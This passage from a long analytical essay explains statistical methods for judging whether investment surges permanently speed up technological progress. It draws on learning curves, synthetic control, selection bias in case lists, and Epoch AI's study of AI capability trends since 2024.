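A longer history helps only a little. With 40 yearly changes instead of ten, the standard error after ten years falls only from 2.2 to 1.8 doublings, because future shocks alone contribute 1.6. Smaller yearly shocks help much more. With shocks of 0.2 doublings, the 2-doubling lead is 4.2 standard errors after four years and 2.2 after ten.

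The forecast is also more precise if shocks fade. With scatter of 0.5 doublings around a fixed line and the same eleven yearly values, its standard error is about 0.7 after four years and 0.9 after ten. But the type of noise also affects whether the forecast starts from the last observed value, as for a random walk, or from the fitted line, as for scatter around a fixed line. If the last year before the surge was one doubling above the line, the two forecasts start a doubling apart, which is half the lead the analyst is trying to measure.

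Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data for 53 technologies. At each date, they estimated the trend from the latest five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Across 6,391 forecasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that come in runs, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Doubling the expected squared error in the example would raise the standard errors from 1.2 and 2.2 doublings to about 1.7 and 3.2.

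Two of their other results are more encouraging. Using more years of history, up to 16, reduced the errors by about as much as expected if the underlying rates were stable, so old data are worth including. The noise also follows a rough pattern, with a yearly standard deviation of about three-quarters of the yearly improvement plus a small constant. This gives about 0.4 doublings for a technology that improves by 0.5 doublings a year. The standard deviation is 0.55 for the price of DRAM memory chips, 0.35 for transistors and 0.22 for solar panels. An analyst with only a few years of pre-surge data can use this pattern to check whether the estimated noise is plausible.

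The formula cannot account for a trend that would have changed even without the surge. In 1975, for example, Moore expected the yearly doubling of chip components to slow to a doubling every two years. If a surge had kept the count doubling every year, the surge would have doubled the rate of progress, but an analyst who extended the old trend would have found no effect.

### Comparing with technologies that had no surge

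Comparisons with other technologies can reveal changes that would have happened without the surge, such as those caused by a recession or by cheaper computers for every engineer. The simplest method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the technology that had the surge.

Suppose the technology with the surge speeds up from 0.5 to 1.0 doublings a year, while a group of technologies without a surge speeds up from 0.3 to 0.4. Subtracting the group's increase of 0.1 from the technology's increase of 0.5 gives an estimated surge effect of 0.4 doublings a year, or 1.6 doublings over four years. Extending the technology's old trend instead would give an estimated effect of 2 doublings over the same period.

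This calculation compares growth rates. The usual version compares levels and requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have gained the same amount without the surge. Technologies rarely meet this condition because their normal growth rates differ so much. In the example, the technology with the surge gains 4 doublings in four years and the comparison group gains 1.6. Of the 2.4 doublings between them, 0.8 come from the first technology's faster normal rate.

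Comparing growth rates requires a weaker assumption, that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the surge. The result still depends on whether that change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The comparison group's rate rose by 0.1 doublings a year, which is an increase of a third. If whatever caused this speeds up every technology by a third, growth without the surge would have been 0.67 doublings a year, and the surge added only 1.3 doublings in total.

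A comparison group removes only the noise that it shares with the technology of interest, and it adds noise of its own. Let J be the number of comparison technologies, all equally noisy, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the yearly shocks of any two technologies. Compared with simply extending the old trend, the error variance changes by a factor of

(1 − ρ)·(1 + 1/J)

Using one comparison technology makes the estimate more precise only if the correlation exceeds 0.5, but with ten, a correlation above 0.09 is enough. A single rival technology is therefore a poor comparison unless the same events affect both, while a broad group helps even when its members have little in common.

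Synthetic control replaces the simple average of the group with a weighted one. As Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains, the analyst first collects a "donor pool" of cases that the event did not affect. The next step is to find the weighted average of these cases that best matches the affected case before the event. The weights w cannot be negative and must add up to one. They minimise

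Σ v·(x − Σ w·x_donor)²

where x is a characteristic of the affected case, such as its growth in a certain period, and v is the importance of matching that characteristic. The outer sum runs over the characteristics and the inner one over the donors. After the event, the same weighted average serves as the counterfactual, and the gap between it and the real outcome is the estimated effect.

Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per person in West Germany, which he studied with Diamond and Hainmueller. A simple average of 16 other rich countries did not follow West German income even before 1990. A weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) followed it closely for the three decades before reunification. Afterward, West German income fell below this weighted average.

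For a technology, the analyst would match performance on a log scale. For example, a weighted average of two technologies that improve by 0.4 and 0.9 doublings a year, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, matches one that improves by 0.5. The method allows the effect to vary from year to year, so it can show whether the gap stays constant or keeps widening after the surge. The analyst can also choose and publish the weights before seeing any post-surge results.

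The method fails if the technology has always grown faster than every member of the donor pool, because no weighted average can grow faster than its fastest member. Abadie suggests that matching changes instead of levels can help when a case is extreme in level, but this does not help when its growth is extreme, and it makes the data noisier. A short history is also a problem, because with ten years of data and 50 donors, some mixture will probably fit well by luck and then diverge from the technology's trend for reasons unrelated to the surge.

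Abadie recommends several checks. One is to move the event to an earlier date. When he and his co-authors pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, the gap between West Germany and the mixture still did not open until about 1990. Another is to remove the donors one at a time to see whether the result depends on any of them. The analyst can also repeat the whole analysis for each donor as if it had experienced the event, and count how many show a gap at least as large relative to their fit before the event. This gives a p-value, but with 16 donors it cannot fall below 1 in 17, or about 6%, and reaching 5% takes at least 19 donors.

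### When the surge also affects the comparison group

Both comparison methods assume that the surge had no effect on the other technologies. Investment surges often violate this assumption by drawing money and engineers away from those technologies. In the German case, reunification may have drawn investment and demand away from Austria, which makes up the largest part of the mixture. Abadie points out that the mixture would then have been too low after 1990, and the estimate would understate the real loss to West Germany.

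For a surge that speeds up progress, the same diversion makes the estimate too high. Suppose a comparison technology would have kept improving by 0.5 doublings a year but slows to 0.4 because its engineers leave for the better-funded field. If the surge actually adds 2 doublings over four years, the estimated gain is 2.4. If the engineers later return and the comparison technology catches up, the gap shrinks, and the technology that had the surge appears to lose part of its gain.

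Spillovers can also lower the estimate. If the surge produces better tools that raise the comparison technology's growth to 0.6 doublings a year, the estimated gain falls to 1.6. Both effects can occur in the same comparison group, so their net direction is hard to guess.

The analyst can drop the affected technologies from the comparison group, but this removes the best matches. Technologies that use the same materials and engineers as the one under study share the most shocks with it, but they are also the most likely to lose staff to the surge or gain tools from it. Abadie describes the same problem with using neighbouring regions as comparisons. The analyst can at least check budgets and employment in each comparison field. If they fell when the surge began, using that field as a comparison probably makes the surge look more effective than it was.

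Timing can bias the comparison too. If companies start hiring and building before a programme officially starts, part of the effect falls into the years the analyst uses for matching. Abadie solves this by dating the event before any such anticipation. A slightly early date does no harm, because the estimated effect can be close to zero in the first years.

### Predicting progress from production

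A third approach models progress from its inputs and then calculates what would have happened with the inputs on their old path. The ideas production function does this for research. For manufacturing costs, the standard model is the learning curve, or experience curve. Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aircraft falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of the number built:

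c = c₀·Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost per unit, Z is experience (measured as cumulative production), and b is the learning exponent. Each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20% if b = 0.32 and by 13% if b = 0.2.

An analyst can estimate the effect of a surge by comparing actual experience with what it would have been without the surge. Suppose that experience normally doubles every two years but doubles every year during a four-year surge. By the end of the surge, experience is four times what it would have been. With b = 0.2, costs are 24% lower as a result, a lead of 0.4 halvings. If production then returns to its old path, the extra units become a shrinking share of total experience, and the lead drops to 0.16 halvings after four years and 0.03 after ten. The lead lasts only if production stays above its old path. A learning curve therefore predicts at most a level shift, unless experience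 keeps growing faster than it did before the surge.

These predictions require an accurate value of b, which we often cannot estimate from ordinary data. The economist William Nordhaus showed why in 2014 with a simple model, which *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes. In this model, costs also fall at a steady rate a for reasons unrelated to the product's own experience, such as better materials from other industries. The model assumes that price equals cost, that demand grows at a rate d when prices are constant, and that each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%, where ε is the elasticity of demand.

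Lower costs then raise sales, which add experience, which lowers costs further. When production grows exponentially, experience grows at the same rate, and the two rates are

yearly fall in cost = (a + b·d)/(1 − b·ε)

yearly growth in experience = (a·ε + d)/(1 − b·ε)

An analyst who explains costs by experience alone estimates the learning exponent as the ratio of the two:

estimated exponent = (a + b·d)/(a·ε + d)

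With a = 0.05, b = 0.2, d = 0.1 and ε = 1, costs fall at 8.75% a year and experience grows at 18.75%. The estimated exponent is 0.47, but the true one is 0.2, so each doubling of experience seems to cut costs by 28% when it really cuts them by 13%. For the surge above, the analyst would report a cost reduction of 48% instead of the true 24%.

The error remains even when experience has no effect. With b = 0 and the other values unchanged, the estimated exponent is 0.33, which implies that cost falls 21% each time experience doubles. That is close to Wright's classic 20%, although none of the fall comes from learning. A good fit between cost and experience is therefore weak evidence that more production would reduce costs.

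The formula also shows that the error comes from omitting the steady improvement a, because when a is zero, the estimated exponent equals b whatever the elasticity. Adding time to the regression to account for a runs into two problems. The first is that demand responds to price. A chance reduction in cost increases sales and therefore experience, and the regression then wrongly attributes that reduction to experience.

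The other problem is that experience usually grows steadily over time. When it grows at a constant rate, its logarithm is a straight line in time, and no amount of data can separate the effect of experience from that of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that a learning curve and a simple time trend then give the same forecasts with the same error variance. Among the 51 products and technologies in the study, experience mostly grew smoothly, and the two methods performed about equally well. Separating the two effects requires production to grow unevenly for reasons unrelated to cost.

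### American production in the Second World War

War production meets both conditions better than almost any peacetime case. American defence spending grew almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the fighting determined what the armed forces ordered. In 1940, the government's rules for awarding contracts listed 12 criteria, including price. By March 1942, only three remained: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Production rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so experience no longer grew at a steady rate.

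Ford's M-20 armoured car shows how this helps. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car fell throughout. If the current pace of production had been reducing those hours, they should have risen when output dropped. This suggests that they fell because of accumulated experience, or simply the passage of time.

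To separate the effects of experience and time, Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of working hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including new data from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products. The third contains ten indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches. They estimated both effects together for each dataset.

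| Dataset | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of experience | Monthly fall from time alone | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs overall. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Leaving time out would have exaggerated the learning exponent by about 17% in the first dataset and almost 80% in the other two. Nordhaus's objection was therefore justified, but extra production still reduced costs with time included.

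Of the three datasets, contract prices give this conclusion the weakest support. Their experience effect is not statistically significant once the regression includes time, and it vanishes if each branch can have its own time trend. Working hours fell fastest partly because most of these series come from the young aircraft industry. New machinery may also have reduced labour more than total cost. The product costs cover the widest range but have only two values per product. For all three datasets, Lafond and colleagues lack monthly data on research spending, which grew very fast during the war and may account for part of both effects.

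Products also varied widely around the averages, with some becoming much cheaper with experience and others hardly at all. Prices at the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods, rose during the war, and Lafond and colleagues excluded it from their main estimate for contract prices. An older study of shipyards by Searle found that rates of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management mattered. The average learning exponent from Lafond and colleagues is thus a poor guide to any single technology, and they recommend stimulating demand only for products whose costs have already fallen with experience.

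Kazuhiro Mishina's detailed study of Boeing's Seattle plant, which built the B-17 bomber, reached a different conclusion after accounting for the plant's growing stock of machinery. Productivity there stopped rising when production slowed, so Mishina rejected cumulative production as the cause of the gains. Lafond and colleagues reply that this pattern does not hold across their data, where current output has almost no effect once the model includes experience and time. Data on Ford's armoured car support their finding, but the B-17 case shows that an average over many products cannot rule out exceptions. The disagreement matters after a surge because gains that depend on expanding production stop when the expansion stops.

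The data end in 1945, so they don't cover peacetime progress after the surge. They show that a surge in demand can speed up cost reductions while it lasts, but not whether the products kept their lead or later improved faster than they would have without the war. The wartime learning exponents also come mainly from long runs of fixed designs, whereas much of the progress in most technologies comes from new designs.

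### Surges that follow faster progress

Even in wartime, money tended to go to producers that were already improving. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants. The production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. In a standard learning-curve regression, the lines with more experience had already been ahead throughout the preceding year. Part of the apparent learning was reverse causality, with high productivity attracting orders.

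To remove it, he used shifts in military strategy. The government might choose a particular bomber factory because it was efficient, but the need for bombers rather than fighters or transport planes depended on the course of the war. He therefore predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other plants that made the same broad type of aircraft. A 1% increase in this predicted demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. The effect was stronger in plants already working close to capacity. He could not establish how long the gains lasted, because he had too little data at longer horizons.

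Demand still raised productivity after the correction, which lends some support to the wartime learning estimates. The evidence from Lafond and colleagues is weakest for aircraft plants, where Ilzetzki found reverse causality. These plants account for 124 of their 152 series on working hours. Reverse causality is a smaller problem for whole products and branches of the War Department, because the government could move orders between factories much more easily than it could replace tanks with ships.

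For a technology as a whole, reverse causality can make a level shift look like a rate change. Suppose a scientific discovery raises growth from 0.5 to 0.8 doublings a year. Investors notice the faster progress and, two years later, start a four-year surge that raises growth to 1.0. Afterwards growth returns to 0.8. The surge added 0.2 doublings a year for four years, leaving a level shift of 0.8 doublings. An analyst who extends the original trend of 0.5 would credit the surge with 2 doublings and conclude that it had permanently raised growth by 0.3 doublings a year.

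The two fast years before the surge could also have been luck. In that case, growth would have returned to 0.5 without the money, and the surge added 2 doublings. An analyst who uses the average growth of the ten years before the surge, including the two lucky ones, gets an old rate of 0.56 and a gain of about 1.8 doublings. The same six years of progress are therefore consistent with a gain of anywhere from 0.8 to 2 doublings, depending on why progress was fast before the surge.

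The order of events does not always show whether spending caused progress or expected progress attracted spending. A speed-up before the spending is a clear warning that progress may have attracted the investment, but the absence of one proves little, because investors may have known about promising laboratory results before any product improved. The reasons for the investment are better evidence. A war or a change of government can start a surge for reasons unrelated to technical progress, whereas private investors usually act because they expect progress. Company records and investors' statements can show which results they were responding to.

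If the speed-up came before the surge, the counterfactual trend should start from the faster rate, but the period between the two is usually too short to estimate that rate precisely. With two years of data and yearly noise of 0.5 doublings, the standard error of the new rate is 0.35, which is larger than the difference between the rates of 0.5 and 0.8. In the example, the analyst would have to report both 0.8 doublings and 2 doublings as possible effects of the surge, along with the assumption behind each.

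## Bias from choosing surges in hindsight

A single surge seldom shows whether spending produces level shifts or rate changes, because its estimated effect depends heavily on the trend analysts assume would have occurred without it. Analysts therefore collect several surges and look for a pattern. They usually recall technologies that suddenly improved faster, check that money was flowing in at the time, and read the start and end dates off the performance chart. Each step favours some cases over others. Adding more cases chosen this way doesn't average out the bias, because they all share it.

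### A surge made of noise

Random variation alone can produce a convincing list. Take a technology that grows by 0.5 doublings a year on average, with lasting yearly shocks of 0.5 doublings and no surge at any time. Divide 32 years of its history into eight four-year windows. Average growth in a window scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√4, or 0.25. The highest of eight random draws lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the steepest window averages

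0.5 + 1.42 × 0.25 = 0.86 doublings a year

That is a doubling time of 14 months instead of 24. An analyst who looks through twenty such technologies can choose from 160 windows, and the steepest averages 1.17.

| | One technology | Twenty technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Windows searched | 8 | 160 |
| Average growth in the steepest window | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Doubling time in that window | 14 months | 10 months |
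| Extra doublings gained in that window | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Chance that some window reaches 1.0 or more | 17% | 97% |

In later years that the analyst has not searched, growth averages 0.5 again, but the technology keeps its extra doublings because the shocks last. The chart shows a temporary speed-up that left a level shift, although no surge took place. The analyst will probably find a surge to match it anyway, since some company or government is often spending more on any given technology.

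The comparison with other years makes the speed-up look even larger. After the analyst removes the best of the eight windows, the other seven average only 0.45, so growth seems to have almost doubled.

### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because they show the result under study is called selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how this misled research on economic development. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

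Geddes scored labour repression on a four-point scale across the developing world and compared it with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression explained 7% of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, but nobody had looked at them, and the theory could not be tested on the five success stories alone. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory, since a fuller analysis might still find an effect.

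Analysts can also select on the outcome indirectly. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth. She had picked the countries by geography, but East Asia was growing unusually fast, so she had in effect selected for fast growth. An analyst who takes all cases from computer hardware makes a similar selection, because progress there has been exceptionally fast.

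For investment surges, the outcome could be faster progress during the surge or long afterwards, and the bias depends on which one attracted attention. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that debates about such bias sometimes stall over what the dependent variable is. Choosing cases for their fast progress during the surge makes level shifts look more common than they are, as in the noise example.

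The reason is regression to the mean. An extreme result usually combines a real difference with good luck, and the luck does not repeat. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured this effect in national economies to test forecasts that China and India would keep growing at their recent pace. Since 1950, a country that grew four percentage points above average in one decade grew only about 1.2 points above average in the next. Using that rate of regression and allowing for China's income level, they predicted that its growth per person would fall from 9.7% a year to 5.0% in the following decade and 3.3% in the one after.

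Unlike countries, technologies that speed up probably tend to fall back towards their own earlier growth rates rather than the average for their group, because long-run growth rates differ greatly among technologies but little among countries.

### Dates that follow the curve

The eight windows in the noise example had fixed boundaries. If the analyst can start a four-year window in any year, the same 32 years contain 29 overlapping windows, and the steepest has a slope that averages between 0.86 and 1.01 doublings a year. Choosing the window's length as well raises the figure further. Searching for a break date creates the same problem. Statistical tests can allow for a search that the analyst reports, but readers of a published list rarely know how many dates its compiler tried.

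The end date matters even more for telling a level shift from a rate change. If a surge "ends" when progress slows, slower progress afterwards is part of the definition. The same problem affects another result from Pritchett and Summers, based on 28 episodes in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. Of the 21 episodes that had ended by 2010, 19 were followed by slower growth. But the dating method generally recognised a slowdown after a speed-up only if growth fell by at least three percentage points, so a country that slowed from 7% to 5% would still count as being in its fast episode. The comparison of fixed decades is better evidence because its dates were not chosen to fit the data.

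Sometimes an apparent trend depends on the year the data end. Geddes describes a study of Chilean inflation by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that competing groups eventually learn that inflation gains them nothing and bring it under control. Inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and was 10% in 1961, when his data ended. Figures up to 1972 show that these were just two unusually good years. An analyst who studies a technology because its latest few data points look steep, or have just flattened, also risks mistaking a brief fluctuation for a lasting change.

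### Missing technologies and missing surges

Most studies include only technologies with long performance records, which technologies abandoned early seldom have. Finance researchers call this survivorship bias. According to the review of earlier work in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026), leaving closed mutual funds out of the data overstates average returns by 1–2% a year. It also makes good performance look more persistent than it is.

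Technology databases have similar gaps. Farmer and Lafond chose their cost data mainly by availability, and many of their chemical series stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, which was reasonable because they wanted to forecast technologies that improve. But one of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had attracted heavy investment and become more expensive. Another was Brazilian ethanol, whose cost fell by about 5% a year but too erratically to pass the test, while American milk passed with a steady 2%. A list of surges taken from the remaining 53 technologies would favour those with smooth, lasting improvement.

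Even where the data exist, people tend to forget surges that had no effect. Suppose that governments and companies launch twenty four-year surges and none has any effect. With the same noise as before, about three of the twenty technologies will still grow by more than 0.75 doublings a year during the surge, and those three will average 0.88. If a historian writes about only these three, readers will see a speed-up in every surge and miss the other 17, which would have shown that the money made no difference.

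### Cases remembered for their later success

The opposite bias arises when people remember a surge because the technology went on to transform an industry. Suppose 100 technologies go through surges and all return to an underlying rate of 0.5 doublings a year. Random shocks still make some grow faster than others over the next 20 years. Their average growth rates over that period have a standard deviation of 0.5/√20, or 0.11, so the ten fastest average about 0.7 doublings a year. They double every 17 months instead of every 24. If these ten become the famous cases, investment surges will seem to cause lasting rate changes.

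The history of rich countries has this bias. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's 1910 income per person at the growth rate of that period, 1.9% a year, would have predicted its 2010 income to within about 1%. They warn that such stability is partly circular, since a country counts as a leading economy today only if it kept growing. A similar forecast would have failed for Argentina, which in 1890 was about as rich as France or Germany and much richer than Sweden.

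A list of surges can include some chosen for a dramatic speed-up and others chosen for their later importance. These two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, and any remaining bias would carry over into an AI forecast based on the list.

### Building the list from spending

The main remedy is to select cases by spending alone. For example, a surge might be defined as a period of at least three years in a row in which inflation-adjusted spending on a technology grows at least twice as fast as its average rate over the previous ten years. The surge ends in the first year that spending growth falls below this threshold, whatever happens to performance.

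The analyst should fix the threshold and the dates before looking at any performance data. Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, offer a model for this kind of work from another field. To measure how central bank decisions affect the economy, they read the minutes and transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings from 1946 to 2016 and looked for policy changes made for reasons unrelated to the current or expected state of the real economy. They set out several rules for using historical records:

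- Use sources from the time, because later accounts may reflect what happened next.
- Decide exactly what counts as a case before reading.
- Read the whole record with equal care, preferably with more than one reader.
- Write down the evidence for each decision so that others can check it.

For technology surges, the equivalent sources are budgets, company accounts and parliamentary records. Histories of successful inventions are much less suitable. Strict criteria will exclude some genuine cases, which Romer and Romer accept because a smaller list makes the estimates less precise but should not bias them. When they repeated their 1989 study with fuller records and improved methods, the estimated effects on the economy were slightly smaller and more precise.

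Next, the analyst lists every surge that meets the rule. If there are too many to study, Geddes recommends drawing a random sample. Some surges will have no usable performance data, but they still belong on the list so that the analyst can estimate how much the missing data could change the result. Suppose 20 surges qualify and the 12 with data gained an average of 2 doublings. If the other 8 gained nothing, the average for all 20 would be 1.2.

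The results should include surges that weren't followed by a speed-up, as well as technologies that sped up without a surge. Geddes makes this kind of comparison to test a theory by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who drew on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to argue that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. Among Latin American countries with the social conditions the theory requires, Geddes found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. This pattern couldn't be seen from Skocpol's three cases. A table of surges and speed-ups needs the same four groups: cases with both, cases with neither, surges without a speed-up, and speed-ups without a surge.

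The last step is to shrink each estimate towards the average for the whole list, because the largest estimates usually owe the most to luck. If V is the variance of the true effects across surges and s is the standard error of one estimate, then

shrunken estimate = average + V/(V + s²) × (estimate − average)

Suppose a complete list of surges gives an average lasting rate change of 0.10 doublings a year, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.30, or a variance of 0.09. With ten years of data before each surge, five years after it and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5, noise accounts for a variance of 0.075. The true effects therefore have a variance of about 0.015, and the shrinkage factor is 0.015/0.09, or one-sixth. A surge with an estimated rate change of 0.50 then has a shrunken estimate of 0.10 + 0.40/6, or 0.17. If the old rate was 0.5 doublings a year, shrinkage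 raises the estimated new doubling time from 12 months to 18.

Shrinkage has to come last because it only works if the average is right. If the list omits the failures, the average is too high, and shrinkage pulls every estimate towards it. An analyst who has good reason to think that certain surges differ from the rest, such as those that created a new mass market, can give them their own average, provided the analyst defines the group before seeing the results.

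### AI Impacts' list of sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to list breaks in technology trends systematically. AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies jump far ahead of their previous trend, to help judge whether AI might do so.

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, many of them from Facebook, Quora and a public appeal. Discover Magazine reported that the group offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for performance data on each suggestion and set many aside because they found none. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

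The final list covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years of progress | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| More than 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

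AI Impacts says that it followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and that they are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, because it was looking for them. Its results therefore don't show that a third of all technologies go through a huge jump. It treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is not strict, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

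The count depended heavily on the choice of measure. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 measures that each tracked a single product feature, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Eight measures of basic physical features produced eight jumps, and six measures closer to a product's main purpose produced two. Nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but the evidence on whether they made explosives more cost-effective was weak. An analyst who chose the measure after the Manhattan Project could therefore make that surge look like either a great success or a doubtful one.

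The number and size of jumps also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. Royal Navy warships show 17 jumps in two measures of size if the researchers assume linear or exponential growth. All 17 disappear if they fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply. With the hyperbola, the jump for the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858, shrinks from about 400 years of expected progress to 11 or 13.

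The investigation nevertheless follows several of the rules for a good list. It uses stated thresholds, publishes its calculations and includes cases in which nothing unusual happened. Penicillin caused no jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, and particle accelerators and chess programs also improved without one. Other cases show large rate changes. The doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press, and the yearly rise in the record temperature for superconductors went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7. These cases show that lasting rate changes can happen, but not how often investment surges cause them. Finding that out would require starting again with cases chosen from spending records.

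Using computers to apply fixed rules to far more data does not remove selection either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components to study sudden advances. It counted an advance whenever the best available performance improved by more than about 26% between one year of usable data and the next. In a detailed study of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, 78% of these episodes lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the total gain, measured on a log scale, came in the first year.

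Starting each window with an advance guarantees a good first year, which may be partly why these figures suggest that components usually improve in short jumps followed by little progress. In the noise example, where the underlying rate never changes, the same rule would raise the first year's share of the average three-year gain from 33% to about 44%. The effect is stronger for capabilities that rarely improve, because the two years after an advance then usually add nothing. For a broader study of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong also required performance to have changed by at least half a doubling. This excluded 105 of the 661 candidates with enough data, so the sample cannot show how often a technology barely improves.

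## Whether AI's speed-ups since 2024 are jumps or lasting rate changes

Most measures of AI ability have risen faster since 2024 than they did before. Investment in AI is still growing rapidly, so all the data since 2024 come from during the surge. The data can show how much faster progress has become and whether the change began with a jump, but they can't yet show whether the faster pace will outlast the growth in spending.

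The speed-up roughly coincided with OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

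### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a log scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, which allows both a jump and a change of slope. A third was a line with at most one bend. The other five steepen continuously, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

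The study also used four versions of the data. The first contained only models that beat all earlier ones, and the second only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by interpolating between records.

The researchers scored each curve by fitting it to the data up to a certain date and measuring its error on the next six months of data. They then added one observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out single observations, or a tenth of the daily data, changed which curve scored best.

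On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The speed-up appeared in all four versions of the data. But on any one measure, several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the study could not determine the new growth rate.

WeirdML showed no break, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change of slope. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.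 Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

None of the study's eight curves can speed up and then slow down again, so it did not test for a temporary speed-up. Separating reasoning models from other models also benefits from hindsight, because the scoring of the ECI starts with data up to June 2024, when nobody outside the companies could have fitted a line to reasoning models.

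Epoch AI estimates that the record ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Straight lines fitted to the published record scores give nearly the same rates and a jump of about 5 points in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the new line was 18 points above the extension of the old one, mostly because of its steeper slope.

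The old pace is the weakest number in this comparison. The record for non-reasoning models barely moved in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It then rose by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Leaving out GPT-4, the oldest of the ten record scores, changes the result considerably:

| Old trend fitted to | Old rate, points a year | New rate ÷ old rate | Lead in June 2026 |
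|---|---|---|---|
| Ten records, from GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 18 points, or 2.8 years |
| Nine records, from Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 1.3 | 11 points, or 1.0 year |

The first row depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% confidence interval from 121 to 130. The second row may understate the speed-up, because the 2024 models in its comparison group may already have benefited from reinforcement learning. Some observers suspected this of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024.

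The start date is uncertain for similar reasons. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the growth rate of the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024 and that of time horizons by 40% in October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning model, so something else may have started the speed-up, or the estimated date may be too early, which can happen when a fit allows a change in slope but no jump.

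Two additions would make a repeat of the study much more informative. It could fit a curve that can bend twice, once there are data from a period of slower spending growth. It could also include a long series of scores on tasks that computers cannot grade automatically, which would show whether the steeper slope extends beyond programming and mathematics.

### The case for a one-time gain

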